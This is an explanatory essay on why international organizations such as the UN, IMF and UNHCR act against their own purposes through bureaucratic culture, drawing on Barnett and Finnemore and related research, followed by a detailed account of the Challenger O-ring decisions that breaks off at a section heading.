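# How International Bureaucracies Defeat Their Own Purposes: Culture, Rules and Expertise in International Organizations

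## Why the staff of an international organization can act on their own

An international organization is a body with its own staff that states set up by agreement to handle something they would struggle to handle alone. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO). Oxfam and Greenpeace also work across borders, but states did not found them, and scholars class them as non-governmental organizations.

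International organizations sometimes work against the purposes for which states created them, as when peacekeepers stand by during a massacre or a refugee agency helps send people back to a country that is still dangerous. One common explanation is that the member states are at fault, since they may underfund an organization, disagree about what it should do, or quietly prefer that it fail. Another, which Barnett and Finnemore set out in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), is that the problem lies in the staff's rules, training and shared habits of thought. This second explanation works only if the staff have some power of their own, which is not obvious, because states write the founding treaty, provide the money and can in principle close the organization.

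### Councils, secretariats and mandates

Government delegates meet in an organization's councils, boards and assemblies to vote on policy and budgets. The permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepare those meetings and carry out the decisions. When the UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states, votes to send peacekeepers, officials of the UN Secretariat in New York plan the mission, deal with its commander and draft the reports from which the Council learns how the mission is going.

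A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give to an organization or a single mission. Mandates are seldom precise, because many governments have to agree on the wording and nobody can foresee every situation the staff will meet. Sometimes states leave them vague on purpose. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a commander who can order a lieutenant to make a frontal assault on a hill at noon, or just to take the hill. The second order gives the lieutenant discretion, because it sets the goal and leaves the tactics open.

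Staff can have discretion on paper but little freedom in practice. Hawkins and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the independent action that remains possible after states have put their controls in place. They give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

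A secretariat's freedom to act depends on the range of issues in its mandate, the tools it has, and above all whether it may use those tools without asking the members first. Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* adds the voting rules. If the members need unanimity to overrule the staff, one friendly government is enough to protect them. The paper follows two cases in which staff used their freedom. Before the 2003 epidemic of the respiratory disease SARS, WHO did not issue travel warnings; its medical professionals started the practice. At the World Trade Organization, which settles trade disputes between states, the judges opened proceedings to non-state actors, who had previously had no standing there. The staff initiated both changes, but they needed at least the silent support of some member states.

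### Weber on offices, rules and expertise

Most accounts of why officials have this kind of influence go back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). His unfinished text *Bureaucracy*, written between 1910 and 1914, lists the features of modern officialdom. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility, defined by laws or regulations. Lower offices answer to higher ones. Officials keep written files, and they keep the office's money apart from their own. They have specialist training, work full time, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An agency with the power to regulate some matter must do so through general rules, and may not issue commands or grant favours case by case, as a ruler who governed the realm like a private household could.

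Weber called the list an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that researchers can compare with real offices to see where they differ. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, complain that later readers have mistaken it both for a description of a real administration and for a recommendation.

Weber named three reasons people accept authority as legitimate: they hold old traditions sacred, they are devoted to an exceptional leader, or they believe that the rules are lawful and that whoever holds the office has the right to apply them. The third is the basis of rational-legal authority, and it is why people obey such officials. People obey a passport officer, for example, without having to admire the officer or know the officer's family, and a replacement would have the same authority. Unlike a vassal, who was loyal to a lord, the officer is loyal to the purpose of the office.

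Expertise is a second source of authority. Officials have training, files and experience that the politicians above them lack, and Weber saw that this gives them power over the politicians. A minister who depends on the department to explain a problem will usually choose among the solutions the department has thought of. Weber admired the precision and continuity of bureaucracy, but he feared that officials would come to dominate the societies they were supposed to serve.

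Weber had states, churches and private firms in mind. Barnett and Finnemore applied his argument to international organizations, where it arguably matters more because a UN official has no police force and collects no taxes. They point out that UN peacekeepers draw part of their authority from the claim that they are neutral and merely carry out Security Council resolutions, and that UN officials work hard to maintain that image. The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, has had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest. Barnett and Finnemore attribute this to its staff of highly credentialed experts and its reputation for technical, apolitical decisions. But the Bank also has rich and powerful shareholders, so the example cannot show how much of its influence comes from expertise alone.

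Barnett and Finnemore emphasize the irony that officials are powerful because they appear not to be exercising power. Officials present themselves as servants of the rules or the evidence, which makes a choice between competing interests look like a technical matter for experts. Scholars call this depoliticization. Weber thought this apparent neutrality could be a myth, since procedures usually reflect some set of cultural values.

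### Classifying, fixing meanings and spreading norms

Barnett and Finnemore describe three things that staff can do with such authority, and none of them requires an army or much money.

The staff of an international organization can classify people. Somebody has to separate refugees from economic migrants, guest workers, exiles and others living outside their own country. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), the UN's refugee agency, has a legal and operational definition that guides its field staff, whose decisions can change the lives of thousands of people. According to the field studies that Barnett and Finnemore cite, UNHCR officials also came to think of refugees as powerless by definition, and concluded that they didn't need to consult refugees about asylum or about going home. No member state had to order this, because it followed from how officials understood the word "refugee".

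Staff can also help define a whole field of activity. When "security" meant safety from foreign armies, generals and defence ministries were responsible for it. Officials in several international organizations argued that it should also cover threats to individuals, including poverty, environmental damage and abuse by their own governments. This broader definition expanded the organizations' work. Once the Security Council treated human rights abuses as a threat to security, as it did during the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, the UN had grounds to get involved in what a government did at home.

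The third activity is teaching states how a proper state behaves, which Barnett and Finnemore call the diffusion of norms. The scope of this teaching tends to grow. For example, the UN and the European Union train police in non-Western countries because their officials believe that Western policing helps democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the police training expands into a package of reforms for much of the state.

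A sceptic can answer that the powerful states liked these categories and norms anyway, so the staff met no resistance in promoting them. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this may be true in a given case. They object to theories that assume organizations have no independence, because a researcher who starts from that assumption has no reason to look for evidence of independence.

### Where do the staff's aims come from?

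Scholars who treat the staff as actors explain the staff's behaviour in two main ways. The first, principal-agent theory, comes from economics, where it describes relationships like the one between a client and a lawyer. A principal gives an agent conditional authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. The member states of an international organization are the principals, and the organization is the agent. The agent may have different aims from the principal and often knows more about the job. Hawkins and colleagues use the word "slack" for independent action that the principal does not want. Slack can be shirking, when the agent does too little, or slippage, when the agent moves policy towards its own preferences.

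States can limit slack by writing tighter contracts, screening the people they hire, demanding reports, or setting up several agents that check one another. These measures take money and effort, so sensible states will put up with some slack where the work is worth it.

Barnett and Finnemore belong to the constructivist school, which holds that social life forms people's interests and that a theory should not take those interests as given. In a secretariat, this means the organization shapes what its staff want as well as what they can do without being stopped. The central concept is organizational culture: the rules, routines and beliefs through which staff interpret the world and judge what is proper. In their view, culture not only gives busy officials shortcuts but also affects which goals they value and which means they regard as reasonable. Divisions within an organization may have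 different cultures. Culture can have good effects, but Barnett and Finnemore also describe five mechanisms by which it produces bad ones.

To explain the WHO travel warnings, a principal-agent theorist would ask what the staff stood to gain and why the member states' controls did not stop them. A constructivist would ask why a group of doctors thought that warning travellers was the obvious thing for a health organization to do. Ege (2020), in *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want*, relates this contrast to the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between a logic of expected consequences, in which people compare the likely results of their options, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what somebody in their position ought to do in a situation like this one.

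To find slack, a researcher using principal-agent theory has to know what the agent wants apart from what the principal wants. Constructivists object that this is hard to establish for an international organization. A lawyer already has a practice and bills to pay before taking on a client, but states created the organization and wrote its mission statement, so it is unclear where a separate set of aims would come from. Researchers usually fill this gap with the American economist William Niskanen's hypothesis that bureaucracies want bigger budgets and more territory. Barnett and Finnemore think this hypothesis fits badly. In the 1990s, for example, many officials of the military alliance NATO and of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations.

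Hawkins and colleagues reply that the theory does not assume any particular aims. Researchers specify them for each case, and can assume altruism as readily as greed. Pollack (2007), in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, likewise attributes some of the criticism of the approach to misreading, and treats other criticisms as disputes that evidence can settle. For instance, a researcher can assume that staff want their organization to grow, then check whether it grows more than its work requires.

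In *Staff Growth in International Organizations*, Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu compared the growth of staff and membership in 27 organizations between 1950 and 2001. Staff numbers rose by 3.2 percent a year and the number of member states by 2.5 percent. Over half a century, that is roughly a fivefold increase in staff and a three-and-a-half-fold increase in members. The gap could reflect empire-building by officials, but it could also reflect new jobs that states kept giving the organizations, so the three economists also controlled for tasks and output where they could.

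So the assumption is testable, but that leaves open where the staff's aims come from, and constructivists need evidence on this too. An organization may attract people who already share an outlook rather than create that outlook. Most surveys cannot distinguish the two because staff answer them only once. *Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2018) compares the answers that the same European Commission officials gave in 2008 and 2014. Between the surveys, the Commission reorganized some departments and rotated some senior managers, which disrupted some officials' work but not others'. If steady contact with the institution shapes people's values, this disruption should affect their answers. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the institution does influence its officials' values, with a strength that varies by gender and age at entry. This is better evidence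 than a single survey can give, but it concerns how internationalist the officials were, which is different from how they judge a loan or a refugee's case.

An independent outlook also need not be harmful. Ege sorted 39 recent journal articles by how they portrayed international officials. Twenty described officials who followed professional norms and served the organization's common goals, nine described self-interested slacking, and five described officials who served the common goals because states were watching them. In the remaining five, officials' own norms led them away from those goals, a pattern Ege calls pathological. Ege counted scholars' portrayals, and some scholars had deduced officials' motives from theory without observing them, so the counts cannot show how often failure occurs.

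Cortell and Peterson combine the two approaches, using culture to explain what the staff want and the mandate and voting rules to explain whether they get it. They also expect the staff of some secretariats to develop aims of their own more readily than others. Officials on loan from their governments are less likely to form a common view because they bring a mixture of outlooks, while professionals with the same training tend to agree on what the mandate means and which tools are proper for carrying it out.

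## Five ways in which bureaucratic culture produces failure

Barnett and Finnemore define dysfunction as behaviour that undermines an organization's stated objectives, and pathology as dysfunction that a researcher can trace to the organization's bureaucratic culture. For example, peacekeepers who abandon the civilians they came to protect are showing dysfunction. This is also pathology if they leave because their superiors believe that protecting anyone means taking sides, but not if they leave because governments refused to send enough troops.

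Barnett and Finnemore judge an organization against its publicly stated mission, though they know that a failure may suit somebody, such as a member state that never wanted the mission to succeed. They use this standard because officials owe much of their authority to the claim that they are effective, so it matters whether that claim is true. Awkwardly, an organization that efficiently carried out a harmful mission would not count as dysfunctional by this standard, and where a mission's goals conflict, almost anything the staff do will undermine one of them.

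### Four kinds of cause

Theories of dysfunction differ over whether the cause is inside or outside the organization, and whether that cause is material (money, staff, military power) or cultural (beliefs, rules, ideas about what is proper). Barnett and Finnemore combine these distinctions in a table and put a familiar body of theory in each cell.

| | Inside the organization | Outside the organization |
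|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Bureaucratic politics | Realism and neoliberal institutionalism |
| **Cultural** | Bureaucratic culture | World polity model |

Researchers could explain in several ways why a UN mission held an election too early in a country just out of a civil war. Bureaucratic politics, an approach associated with the political scientist Graham Allison, treats decisions as the result of bargaining between departments over budgets, staff and territory. A researcher who favoured it would look for an elections office that stood to gain. Realists and neoliberal institutionalists, who both regard states as the main actors in world politics, would suspect that governments wanted their troops home. According to the world polity model, organizations adopt whatever the surrounding world considers legitimate, whether or not it works, so the mission held a vote because everybody expects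 a proper state to have one. A researcher who studied bureaucratic culture would say that the mission's own staff had come to see an election as the natural last step of any operation.

All four could be partly true of the same election. Barnett and Finnemore also concede that many scholars of culture would refuse to separate an organization from its surroundings, because pressure from states helps form its culture. They make these distinctions for clarity.

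They trace the failures in the "bureaucratic culture" cell to two ordinary features of office life. Officials follow rules and routines, which let them respond to each request quickly and predictably but also let them stop asking what the response is for. Officials also specialize, which makes them good at their own part of the work but narrows their view of the rest. Every bureaucracy needs both features, and the five mechanisms are ways in which they go wrong.

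### When the procedure becomes the goal

Weber recognized that the procedures that allow a bureaucracy to do its job could become ends in themselves. Barnett and Finnemore call this the irrationality of rationalization. Staff adopt a procedure because it serves the mission, and over time they become skilled at it and comfortable with it. When a new task arrives, they describe it in a way that fits the procedure. Eventually the procedure determines the organization's goals. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer of the World Bank who found that its staff kept collecting the data they had always collected and derived development goals from those data, instead of choosing the goals first and then collecting the data they needed.

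Their main example is the elections that the UN and other organizations hold in countries recovering from war. The purpose of such a mission is presumably to leave behind a peaceful, stable and just government. That takes years and is hard to measure, whereas anyone can see whether a vote has taken place. Elections therefore became the accepted sign that an operation had succeeded and could end. Officials held elections even when the evidence suggested that voting was premature or would do harm, and they often acknowledged this. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

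The sign to look for is an organization that reports success because it completed a procedure, even though the procedure did not achieve its purpose. An early election alone is not enough evidence, since impatient governments could have forced it. A researcher would also need internal documents or interviews that show staff treating the vote as the goal.

### When one rule has to fit every country

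An international organization works in many countries, so its officials need rules and categories that leave out local detail. They justify this by assuming that technical knowledge carries over from one place to another. This assumption is often sound, but bureaucratic universalism occurs when it is wrong and officials apply a general rule to a case whose circumstances make the rule unsuitable.

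In 1997 investors lost confidence in several Asian economies, and their currencies fell rapidly. The IMF, which lends to governments in financial crises and attaches conditions to the loans, prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly the remedy it had used in Latin America. Budget cuts make sense when a government has overspent, but the Asian governments had not, and austerity did little to reassure investors. According to Barnett and Finnemore, the IMF later admitted that the remedy had made matters worse.

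Their other example is Yasushi Akashi, a UN envoy. The UN has long been committed to neutrality, which in practice means that its staff avoid using force or appearing to favour one side. Akashi had applied this principle with some success in Cambodia before he became the UN's special representative in the former Yugoslavia. In Bosnia, UN forces were supposed to protect civilians in several safe havens. Akashi's critics say that he failed to see how much Bosnia differed from Cambodia, and so did not use force to defend the havens when it was appropriate and likely to work. Much of the argument depends on the critics' judgement about force. If force would have failed anyway, Akashi's caution may have been a reasonable reading of Bosnia rather than a habit from Cambodia.

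Universalism is easy to confuse with the irrationality of rationalization, because in both cases officials use a familiar tool. But the IMF's economists never lost sight of their goal, which was to stop the currencies from falling; they chose the wrong means for those countries. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the staff would do if they became convinced that the local facts were different. Economists who had merely overgeneralized would change the prescription, while officials for whom the election had become the goal would hold it anyway. In the records, universalism should appear as nearly identical advice to countries with different problems, supported more by precedents from elsewhere than by local evidence.

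### When exceptions become normal

Barnett and Finnemore take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined it in her study of the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The process begins with a rule meant to prevent accidents or bad decisions. Circumstances change, and officials make a small exception after working out that the added risk is acceptable. Nothing terrible happens, so they make the exception again, with less discussion each time. When some of them move to other jobs, their successors learn the practice as it now stands and may never hear that anyone once considered it dangerous.

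The evidence for this mechanism is a change in the files, where staff at first have to argue for the practice and get senior approval, but later do the same thing, or something riskier, without giving reasons. If officials openly debate a rule and then replace it, they may be making a mistake, but they have not normalized deviance, because everybody knows the standard has changed.

In normalization of deviance, staff gradually abandon a rule that still serves its purpose. This is nearly the opposite of the irrationality of rationalization, in which they cling to a rule that no longer does. Including both makes the typology harder to refute, because a critic can blame an organization's culture for either rigidity or flexibility. Barnett and Finnemore had the least evidence for normalization of deviance. They knew of no study that had looked for it in an international organization, and offered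 one possible example, UNHCR's gradual loosening of its rule that refugees should return home only voluntarily.

### When news from outside does not get in

Insulation means that an organization receives or uses little outside information about how well it performs. Barnett and Finnemore give two main causes. The first is professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as what to know. Doctors learn to put life above everything else, for example, and economists learn to prize efficiency. When an organization hires many people with the same training, their worldview can become the only one within it. The second cause is a lack of pressure. A company that sells bad products loses customers, but many international organizations have no competitors and no agreed measure of output, and governments may value them mainly for what they represent.

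Staff in this position start to see the world through the organization's own categories and routinely overlook information they need. Barnett and Finnemore's main example is the anthropologist James Ferguson's account of the World Bank in Lesotho, where the Bank described the country as one that suited its own skills. They also cite the peacekeeping scholar Jarat Chopra on the UN's conferences about the lessons of its failed intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s. Chopra says the organizers arranged these conferences so that nothing damaging to the UN's record could emerge. After a failure, officials sometimes introduce new criteria under which it counts as a success.

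To identify insulation, a researcher has to show that important information existed, that the staff could have obtained it, and that they either did not collect it or did not act on it. Universalism also involves neglected local facts, but at a different stage. Officials who apply the wrong general rule can correct it if reports from the field reach them and they take those reports seriously. Insulation prevents this correction, so the two do more damage together than either would alone.

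### When divisions pull in different directions

Cultural contestation occurs when staff lack the widely shared outlook that insulation depends on. Divisions employ different professions, deal with different outsiders and remember different episodes in the organization's history, so they come to understand its overall mission differently. Senior managers can settle a dispute by silencing one side, but then they lose the expertise they created that division to provide. More often they settle it only partly, and the organization adopts policies that work against each other.

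Barnett and Finnemore regard Bosnia as the classic case. Many UN officials believed that the organization's moral standing and ability to persuade depended on its impartiality, while relief agency staff cared most about helping people in need. Security Council resolutions authorized "all necessary means" to deliver aid and protect civilians in the safe havens, but officials feared that using those means would make the UN a party to the war and weaken it in future conflicts. The resulting policies contradicted one another and did not adequately protect or supply the people concerned. Shashi Tharoor, a UN official closely involved in the decisions, remarked on how hard it was to "make war and peace with the same people" at the same time and in the same territory.

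The most similar explanation in the table is bureaucratic politics, which also predicts quarrels between divisions, but over money and posts. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking whether a bigger budget for both sides would end the quarrel. It would not have done so in Bosnia, where the two groups disagreed about what the UN was for. A later article, *Mirror, mirror, on the wall*, extends the point from divisions to whole organizations. Most organizations both run operations and promote international norms, and most are made up of independent experts but controlled by member states. When these identities conflict, staff have to put one above another.

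### What makes the mechanisms worse

The irrationality of rationalization, universalism and the normalization of deviance all follow from the basic features of bureaucracy, so Barnett and Finnemore expect to find them in every bureaucracy to a limited degree. Three conditions can make them more severe and can also cause insulation and cultural contestation.

- **A vague mission.** If nobody can say what success would look like, a completed procedure can easily stand in for it, and each division can claim that its own version of the mission is the true one.
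- **Weak feedback.** Staff who seldom learn the results of their work have no occasion to notice that a rule does not fit or that an exception has become dangerous.
- **Strong professionalism.** A common training gives staff confidence in general rules and a shared idea of which facts matter. If different professions dominate different divisions, it gives them grounds for conflict instead.

Barnett and Finnemore think the UN is especially prone to contestation because it has a broad mandate and many divisions with different histories. An organization with one narrow technical task should have less contestation, but may be more prone to insulation if all its staff come from the same profession.

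Barnett and Finnemore call the link between these mechanisms and failure probabilistic. Bureaucratic culture makes certain kinds of failure possible, and sometimes likely, but an organization may have all the risk factors and still do its job. They compare their explanation to knowledge of the structure of DNA, which allows biologists to make causal arguments about disease. The comparison is partly fair, but epidemiologists can also say how much a given gene raises the risk of an illness, and Barnett and Finnemore offer no such figures. Without them, a single organization's success or failure can neither refute the theory nor do much to confirm it.

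The list is also partly circular. Weak feedback is supposed to help cause insulation, but insulation is partly defined as failing to receive or use feedback. To separate the two, a researcher would have to measure outside pressure first, for instance by checking whether the organization has competitors or produces something outsiders can count, and only then examine what the staff do with the information they get.

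### From failure to expansion: the 2004 book

The 1999 article illustrates most of its mechanisms in a paragraph or two each, drawing largely on other people's research. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore replaced these short illustrations with three long case studies. They examined how the IMF used its expertise to become more deeply involved in national economies, how UNHCR redefined the category of refugee and decided when to send people home, and why the UN Secretariat did not recommend intervention in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide.

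The book also gives more weight to growth. Officials with authority of their own can take an organization into areas that its founders never intended, and they may do so because their expertise helps them see new problems that seem to need solving. In a review of *Rules for the World*, Culpepper (2006) highlights the book's claim, based on its case studies, that "mission creep", the gradual widening of an organization's tasks, is rooted in bureaucratic culture and not in the demands of states. But an organization may perform its new tasks well, so the accounts of expansion and pathology need separate evidence.

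Liu (2026) finds that an international organization contracts when the priorities of its most powerful member shift elsewhere. This suggests that culture alone does not explain expansion, because expansion driven only by the staff's convictions should continue after that member loses interest. Officials may still propose the new tasks, but Liu's finding suggests that they keep them only while an important state approves. The finding concerns what organizations work on and is not direct evidence of how well they do it.

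### Do the five categories hold up?

The categories overlap, and Barnett and Finnemore doubt that any of the mechanisms will appear alone in a real case. They use two of them to explain why UN forces did not defend the safe havens in Bosnia. One passage attributes this to Akashi's habit from Cambodia (universalism), and another to a clash between neutrality and humanitarian aid (contestation). These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications. If Akashi's habit was the main cause, UN policy should have been consistently cautious, and an envoy with other experience might have acted differently. If the clash was the main cause, policy should have wavered under any envoy as one group or the other gained influence. Barnett and Finnemore describe the policies as contradictory, which fits contestation better, but they do not test one explanation against the other.

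The theory also gives little guidance about which direction a mistake will take. Peacekeeping troops train to stand between two national armies that have agreed to their presence. Barnett and Finnemore cite some observers who believed that these troops brought the equipment and mindset of that job into civil conflicts, and so behaved too aggressively. According to the critics, Akashi was too restrained. These examples do not contradict each other, because they concern different people, and in both, habits from one setting did not suit another. But no one could have predicted from the general theory alone whether a mission would use too much force or too little. They would also have needed to know the habits of the particular people in charge.

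The mechanisms alone also cannot explain why some organizations succeed, because successful organizations have rules, specialists and general categories too. Barnett and Finnemore accept this. They say routines make bureaucracies competent, and they treat the effects of any given culture as a matter for research. The studies collected in Dijkzeul and Beigbeder's *Rethinking International Organizations* (2002) describe pathologies in fundraising, diplomacy and fieldwork, but also stress what these organizations do well, such as acting as intermediaries. Professional groups can also correct an organization's problems. *Internal Dynamics as Drivers of Change in International Organizations* (2023) uses the history of the World Bank's Economics Department to argue that professions and internal units can initiate change in what an organization does.

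The variation exists even within a single agency. *Beyond the Mandate*, an essay from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, describes UNHCR as culturally uneven. Some teams, it says, have developed more adaptive ways of protecting refugees and often perform better under pressure. The essay offers little evidence for this. If it is right, comparing UNHCR's teams would be a good test of culture's effect, because they share a mandate and member states, so neither could explain differences in their results.

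A more serious difficulty is that Barnett and Finnemore chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Studying only failures can show how a procedure contributed to a disaster, but not that the procedure makes disaster more likely. If researchers found rigid procedures in ten failed missions, for example, ten successful missions might have had equally rigid ones.

The theory in *Rules for the World* may also exaggerate how much the staff of a typical organization shape events, because two of its three cases, the IMF and UNHCR, come from the most active end of the range. *A Matter of Style* (Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach, 2020) compared the informal working routines of eight international administrations, using more than 100 interviews with experts. Some push for particular policies, some concentrate on strengthening their own institution, and those that the book calls entrepreneurial do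 both. It classes the IMF and UNHCR as entrepreneurial, and the administrations of NATO and the International Labour Organization as servants.

Defenders have a reasonable answer to part of this. Barnett and Finnemore were arguing against theories that left little room for persistent, self-defeating behaviour, so they only needed to show that such behaviour occurs and that culture can plausibly produce it. A few well-chosen failures can do that. They did not claim to know how often it happens, and they asked for detailed research on how policies originate and what becomes of them. This defence is weaker when other writers use the five mechanisms to predict how an organization will behave, because prediction requires knowing how often such behaviour occurs, and the original cases cannot establish that.

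### Attempts to measure culture

Measuring those frequencies requires observing culture separately from its supposed results. It is circular to infer from a failed project that an organization has a bad culture and then use that culture to explain the failure. In *The Cultures of International Organizations*, Nelson and Weaver (2014) argue that scholars have to define culture in a way that lets them observe it, and then establish how much it matters relative to political power and material interests.

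One method is ethnographic fieldwork inside the organization. Sarfaty used it at the World Bank in *Why Culture Matters in International Institutions* to study why human rights remained marginal there. A researcher can record informal norms, incentives and how staff make decisions before knowing how a project turns out. But fieldwork takes so long that few people can do it in more than one organization, and a single case gives no basis for comparison.

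Surveys make it easier to compare organizations. Hug (2025), in *The values of staff in international organizations*, surveyed several and found that staff in humanitarian bodies hold different values from staff in technical ones. Hug found no evidence that the workplace had produced the difference, and thinks it more likely that people choose employers who share their values. This is in tension with Murdoch and colleagues' conclusion about the European Commission, though the disagreement may come from the different organizations or methods studied. Barnett and Finnemore's theory can accommodate self-selection, because their argument about professionalism needs only a concentration of like-minded people, which recruitment can produce as well as socialization can. But self-selection does change the remedy, since an organization whose recruits bring its culture with them will have to hire differently,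 and reorganizing its offices will achieve little.

Other surveys show that speaking of one culture per organization can be misleading. *Gender in International Bureaucracies* (Coleman, Oksamytna and colleagues, 2025) analysed four surveys by the union of UN field staff from 2020 and 2021. The union had about 6,750 members, of whom 27 percent replied on average. One survey included 28 questions about trust, which the researchers combined into three scores running from −3 to 3. Average scores were 1.51 for relations with peers, 1.07 for feedback and performance appraisal, and 0.57 for management and supervisors. Women's scores were about 0.4 points lower than those of comparable men. The union's surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such gap, so women were not just answering every question more negatively. People in the same missions, under the same rules, thus reported noticeably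 different workplaces. The low score for management may also indicate a problem with feedback inside the organization, although the surveys did not measure whether the missions achieved their aims.

That link is often missing. In *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, Bauer and colleagues (2024) study the working styles of international administrations and their potential for influence, but an influential secretariat may use its influence well or badly. To test the five mechanisms, researchers need measures of both culture and performance for the same offices, preferably with predictions written down beforehand.

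In *Managing Turnover*, Heinzel and Tobin plan a survey of World Bank staff that comes closer to this. Organizations rotate staff to keep them impartial, prevent corruption and spread good practice, but an office can also lose institutional memory with each move, and that loss is a step in the normalization of deviance. Heinzel and Tobin expect turnover to do the most harm when a departure is unplanned or breaks up an established working relationship, or when the handover is poor, especially in fragile countries.

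## How exceptions become normal: the Challenger launch decision

The detailed evidence for the normalization of deviance comes from the American space agency, NASA, rather than from an international organization. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had known for more than four years that gas could burn the seals in these joints, but NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

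The standard study of how this happened is Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Diane Vaughan had previously studied corporate misconduct and expected to find more of it at NASA, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She changed her mind after studying sources that included 160 interviews from the official inquiry and 122,000 pages of NASA material. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explained that behaviour that looks deviant to outsiders can become acceptable to people inside an organization. "Deviance" here means a departure from what the design or the safety rules required, which need not involve breaking a law or disobeying an order.

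### The seals, flight by flight

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between the cases. The second ring was a backup, and putty was supposed to keep burning gas away from both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

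Doubts about the joint began before the first flight. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint's metal parts away from each other instead of together, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers did not think the movement would cause significant problems. NASA used larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

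Gas first eroded a ring, to a depth of 0.053 inches, on the second flight in November 1981. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so they reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so a senior official signed a waiver in March 1983. The justification cited successful tests and the record of the Titan rocket, whose joints had only one ring. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

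On the tenth flight, in February 1984, gas damaged rings in two joints. This time Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5 percent. NASA approved the next flight, accepting that rings might erode up to the calculated limit, although the design had ruled out such damage.

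NASA had meanwhile raised the air pressure in its leak tests of the joints, because the putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. One of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, the type that workers assembled at the launch site and that later failed on Challenger. Six of the next fifteen flights had damage or heat marks in those joints.

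The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the main ring in a field joint, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The analysis took up 18 pages at one level of review but was cut to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the top level.

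After the seventeenth flight, in April 1985, inspectors found that the main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which was supposed to hold until staff solved the problem or could show that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He said that the weaker leak test had missed a bad ring and that the stronger test would catch the next one. At the Commission's hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride pointed out that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the field joints.

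By January 1986, inspectors had found damage or heat marks on the seals after 14 of the 24 flights. On seven of those flights, the damage or marks were in a field joint.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. They had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Thiokol regarded the backup ring as reliable only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, so if cold slowed the main ring, the joint might not seal.

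Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone that evening. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the conversation from testimony. When somebody asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

That objection seemed strong because the participants compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage or heat marks, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The stronger leak test might account for some of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it. But if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the fifteen flights after that change would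 all be among the six with damage is only about 1 in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because it uses a cut-off chosen after the accident.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Lund testified afterwards that contractors normally had to prove that a flight was safe, but that night they had tried and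 failed to prove that it was unsafe.

The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

### Did anyone break the rules?

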